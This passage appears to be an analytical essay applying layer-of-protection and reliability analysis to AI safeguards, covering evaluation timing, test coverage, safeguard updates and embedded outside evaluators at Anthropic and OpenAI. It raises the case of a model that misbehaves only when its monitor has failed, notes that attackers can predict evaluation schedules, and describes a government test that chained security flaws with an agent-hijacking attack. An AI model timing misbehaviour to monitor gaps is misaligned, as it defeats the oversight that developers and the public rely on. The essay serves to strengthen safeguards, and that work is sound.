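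*Cyber LOPA* (2020) extended layer-of-protection analysis to attacks on a plant's control and safety systems, but the method still requires a probability for each attack. Nagaraj and Lee argue that in an intentional attack, the attacker chooses such parameters. They also point out that an attacker can predict a staggered schedule. The developer could pick the dates at random instead, but this would lose part of the benefit of staggering. If every offset is equally likely, the expected joint failure probability in the sawtooth example is 1%, compared with 0.83% for evenly spaced evaluations. Changing the dates each time, so that nobody can learn them, would also make the intervals uneven and raise each safeguard's average failure probability.

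The attacker may be the model itself. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) notes that AI systems can actively exploit vulnerabilities, which mechanical equipment cannot do. If a model misbehaved only when its monitor had failed, every demand on the monitor would coincide with a failure, and the average failure probability would be a poor measure of the risk.

### Evaluations that miss failures and repairs that don't last

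An evaluation may also miss a hidden failure. Suppose evaluations in the 90-day example reveal only half of the hidden failures, and the rest remain until the developer replaces the safeguard after a year. Using the exact curve, the average failure probability of each safeguard then rises from about 0.09 to 0.22. The product of the two averages rises more than fivefold, which is a larger change than any choice of evaluation dates makes in this example.

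Low coverage is plausible. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results hold outside the settings tested. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if the same kind of model writes, defends and tests software, the tester will miss the same flaws as the other two.

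Finding a failure doesn't guarantee a repair either. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a game-theoretic model of attackers and defenders, assumes that the defender permanently fixes every reported weakness by the next round, but warns that a detector may correctly identify a failure that has no effective patch. A later change may also make a defence fail an old test again. In both cases, the failure probability starts the next test interval above zero.

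### New models and unknown failure rates

Staff can update a classifier in March and a monitor in April, but a new model changes both safeguards' tasks on the same day. If the release makes each safeguard fail half the time for four and a half days, the joint failure probability is 1.29% regardless of when staff schedule their updates. Releasing the model to a small group first wouldn't lower that probability, though fewer harmful requests would probably arrive while the safeguards were weaker.

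The other obstacle is the lack of failure rates for AI safeguards. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposed judging machine-learning components by rates of dangerous failure taken from a standard for safety sensors. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) concluded that failure probabilities are harder to assess for AI safeguards than for reactor systems, partly because AI safeguards can fail in more ways. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* adds that past failures may be a poor guide when capabilities advance quickly.

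When there is no evidence about how safeguard failures depend on each other, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the full range of joint probabilities consistent with the individual averages. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, that range is 0 to 10%. Multiplying the averages gives 1%, and testing both safeguards at the same times gives 1.33% if their failure probabilities rise linearly from zero between tests. Both figures are near the bottom of the range.

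Testing the safeguards together measures their joint failure rate directly, without multiplying averages. According to *R-BED*, 299 independent attempts without a joint failure would show with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below 1%. Telling 1.33% apart from 1% would take about 4,500 attempts. The attempts must also resemble normal use, including its timing. If testers made every attempt in the week after the re-evaluation, they would see almost no joint failures in the sawtooth example and far too many in the update example.

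Separate tests can also miss combinations of flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The testers found two conventional security flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) measures how the errors of several kinds of safeguard for AI agents are related. It cites the beta factor and earlier findings that when models from different vendors both get a case wrong, they usually give the same wrong answer. A monitor bought from another company may therefore be less independent than a developer expects.

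### Separate dates or one date

Updating safeguards on different dates requires no new technology. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), an account of safeguards for AI agents in commercial use, describes releasing changes to the guardrail's rules separately from changes to the infrastructure. This was meant to let staff revise the rules quickly without endangering the running system, but it would also let a developer give each safeguard its own update date. The main drawback is extra testing, because every intermediate combination of old and new versions is in use for a while.

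A good argument for updating everything together is that a classifier trained on the old model's answers may not recognise harmful answers from the new one, so delaying its update would leave a badly fitting safeguard in place. The update example gives a rough threshold for when this matters. If the monitor changes on the day of the model release and the classifier a week later, the delay lowers the joint failure probability as long as the old classifier misses less than about 47% of the new model's harmful answers. If it misses 20%, the joint probability is 0.60%, compared with 1.29% for updating both at once. If it misses 60%, the delay raises the joint probability to 1.6%.

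The developer could also keep the old classifier running beside the new one for a week and block anything that either flags. That takes more computing power and probably blocks more harmless requests, but it avoids choosing between a badly fitting safeguard and an untested one. Delaying the model's release until both updated safeguards have passed a joint test would be safer still.

### More tests between the scheduled ones

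Engineers who find one valve stuck usually check the others at once. Evaluating the other safeguards whenever one is found to have failed would lower the joint failure probability by only about a tenth, from 0.83% to 0.74%, in the 90-day example with independent failures and evaluations 45 days apart. It would require about one extra evaluation for every five or six scheduled ones. The better reason to do it is that a jailbreak found against one safeguard may work on another. Red-teamers can immediately try that attack on the remaining safeguards, which should take much less time than a full evaluation.

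A check after every change matters more if updates cause the weakness. If such a check shortened the weak period in the update example from four and a half days to one, the joint failure probability with simultaneous updates would fall from 1.29% to 0.32%. Separating the updates as well would bring it down to 0.06%. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends running each new version on a fixed set of old requests and a fresh set of unfamiliar ones. Staff then measure how often the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or refusing, and inspect those cases. This comparison misses cases where both versions answer but the new answer is more dangerous, so someone also has to check the content.

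Event-triggered checks depend on someone noticing the event. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer for tying evaluations to meaningful new capabilities, because a jump in capabilities may already exceed the safeguards by the time anyone notices it. Developers therefore also need a fixed maximum interval between evaluations.

Continuous monitoring can reduce the joint failure probability more than staggering evaluations does, even if it misses many failures. Suppose that in the 90-day example, monitoring catches half of each safeguard's failures, staff fix those in an average of three days, and the other half remain until the shared evaluation date. The joint failure probability falls from 1.33% to 0.37%, compared with 0.83% with staggered evaluations and no monitoring. This assumes that the failures monitoring misses in one safeguard are independent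 of those it misses in the other, which is doubtful if the same team or model monitors both.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) gives an example of frequent repair. Sangfor, a security company, used an automated system to update its guardrail, and over two months the system added protection against 14 of 15 new kinds of threat. The last version outperformed unchanged guardrails up to five times its size on six of these threats. The system's developers wrote the paper, which does not cover the joint failure of several safeguards.

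Detecting a failure quickly helps little if the damage is immediate. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if no review can intercept an irreversible action, monitoring leaves the probability of that action unchanged. They recommend preventing such actions instead, for example by removing the capability or permission altogether. Their result does not apply to a safeguard that holds an action until someone has checked it.

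### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Their main value in addressing joint failure of safeguards would be to find failures that the developer's own tests miss. They could also learn when each safeguard was last tested, which isn't in the published policies.

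Anthropic has gone further in granting access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and internal access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

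Who pays the evaluators also matters, because an evaluator with a reason to please the developer may report fewer failures, which amounts to lower test coverage in the calculation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work of Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

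OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but objects that they get much less access than an employee and that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the team members and can choose which staff they speak to. These limits make it easier for a failure to stay hidden, whether or not anyone intends that.

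Two of the assessments address test coverage directly. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce, a research lab, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Such work could help estimate coverage. If METR found 20 failures and OpenAI's own checks had already caught 15 of them, a rough estimate of the checks' coverage would be 75%, as long as the two searches don't tend to miss the same failures. That condition may not hold. When METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion in the summer, its team had six days on site and so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

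The OpenAI assessments also have fixed lengths. A team of six from Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, will spend four months at the company. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and the two organisations plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. A safeguard that fails after the assessors leave may stay broken until the next evaluation.
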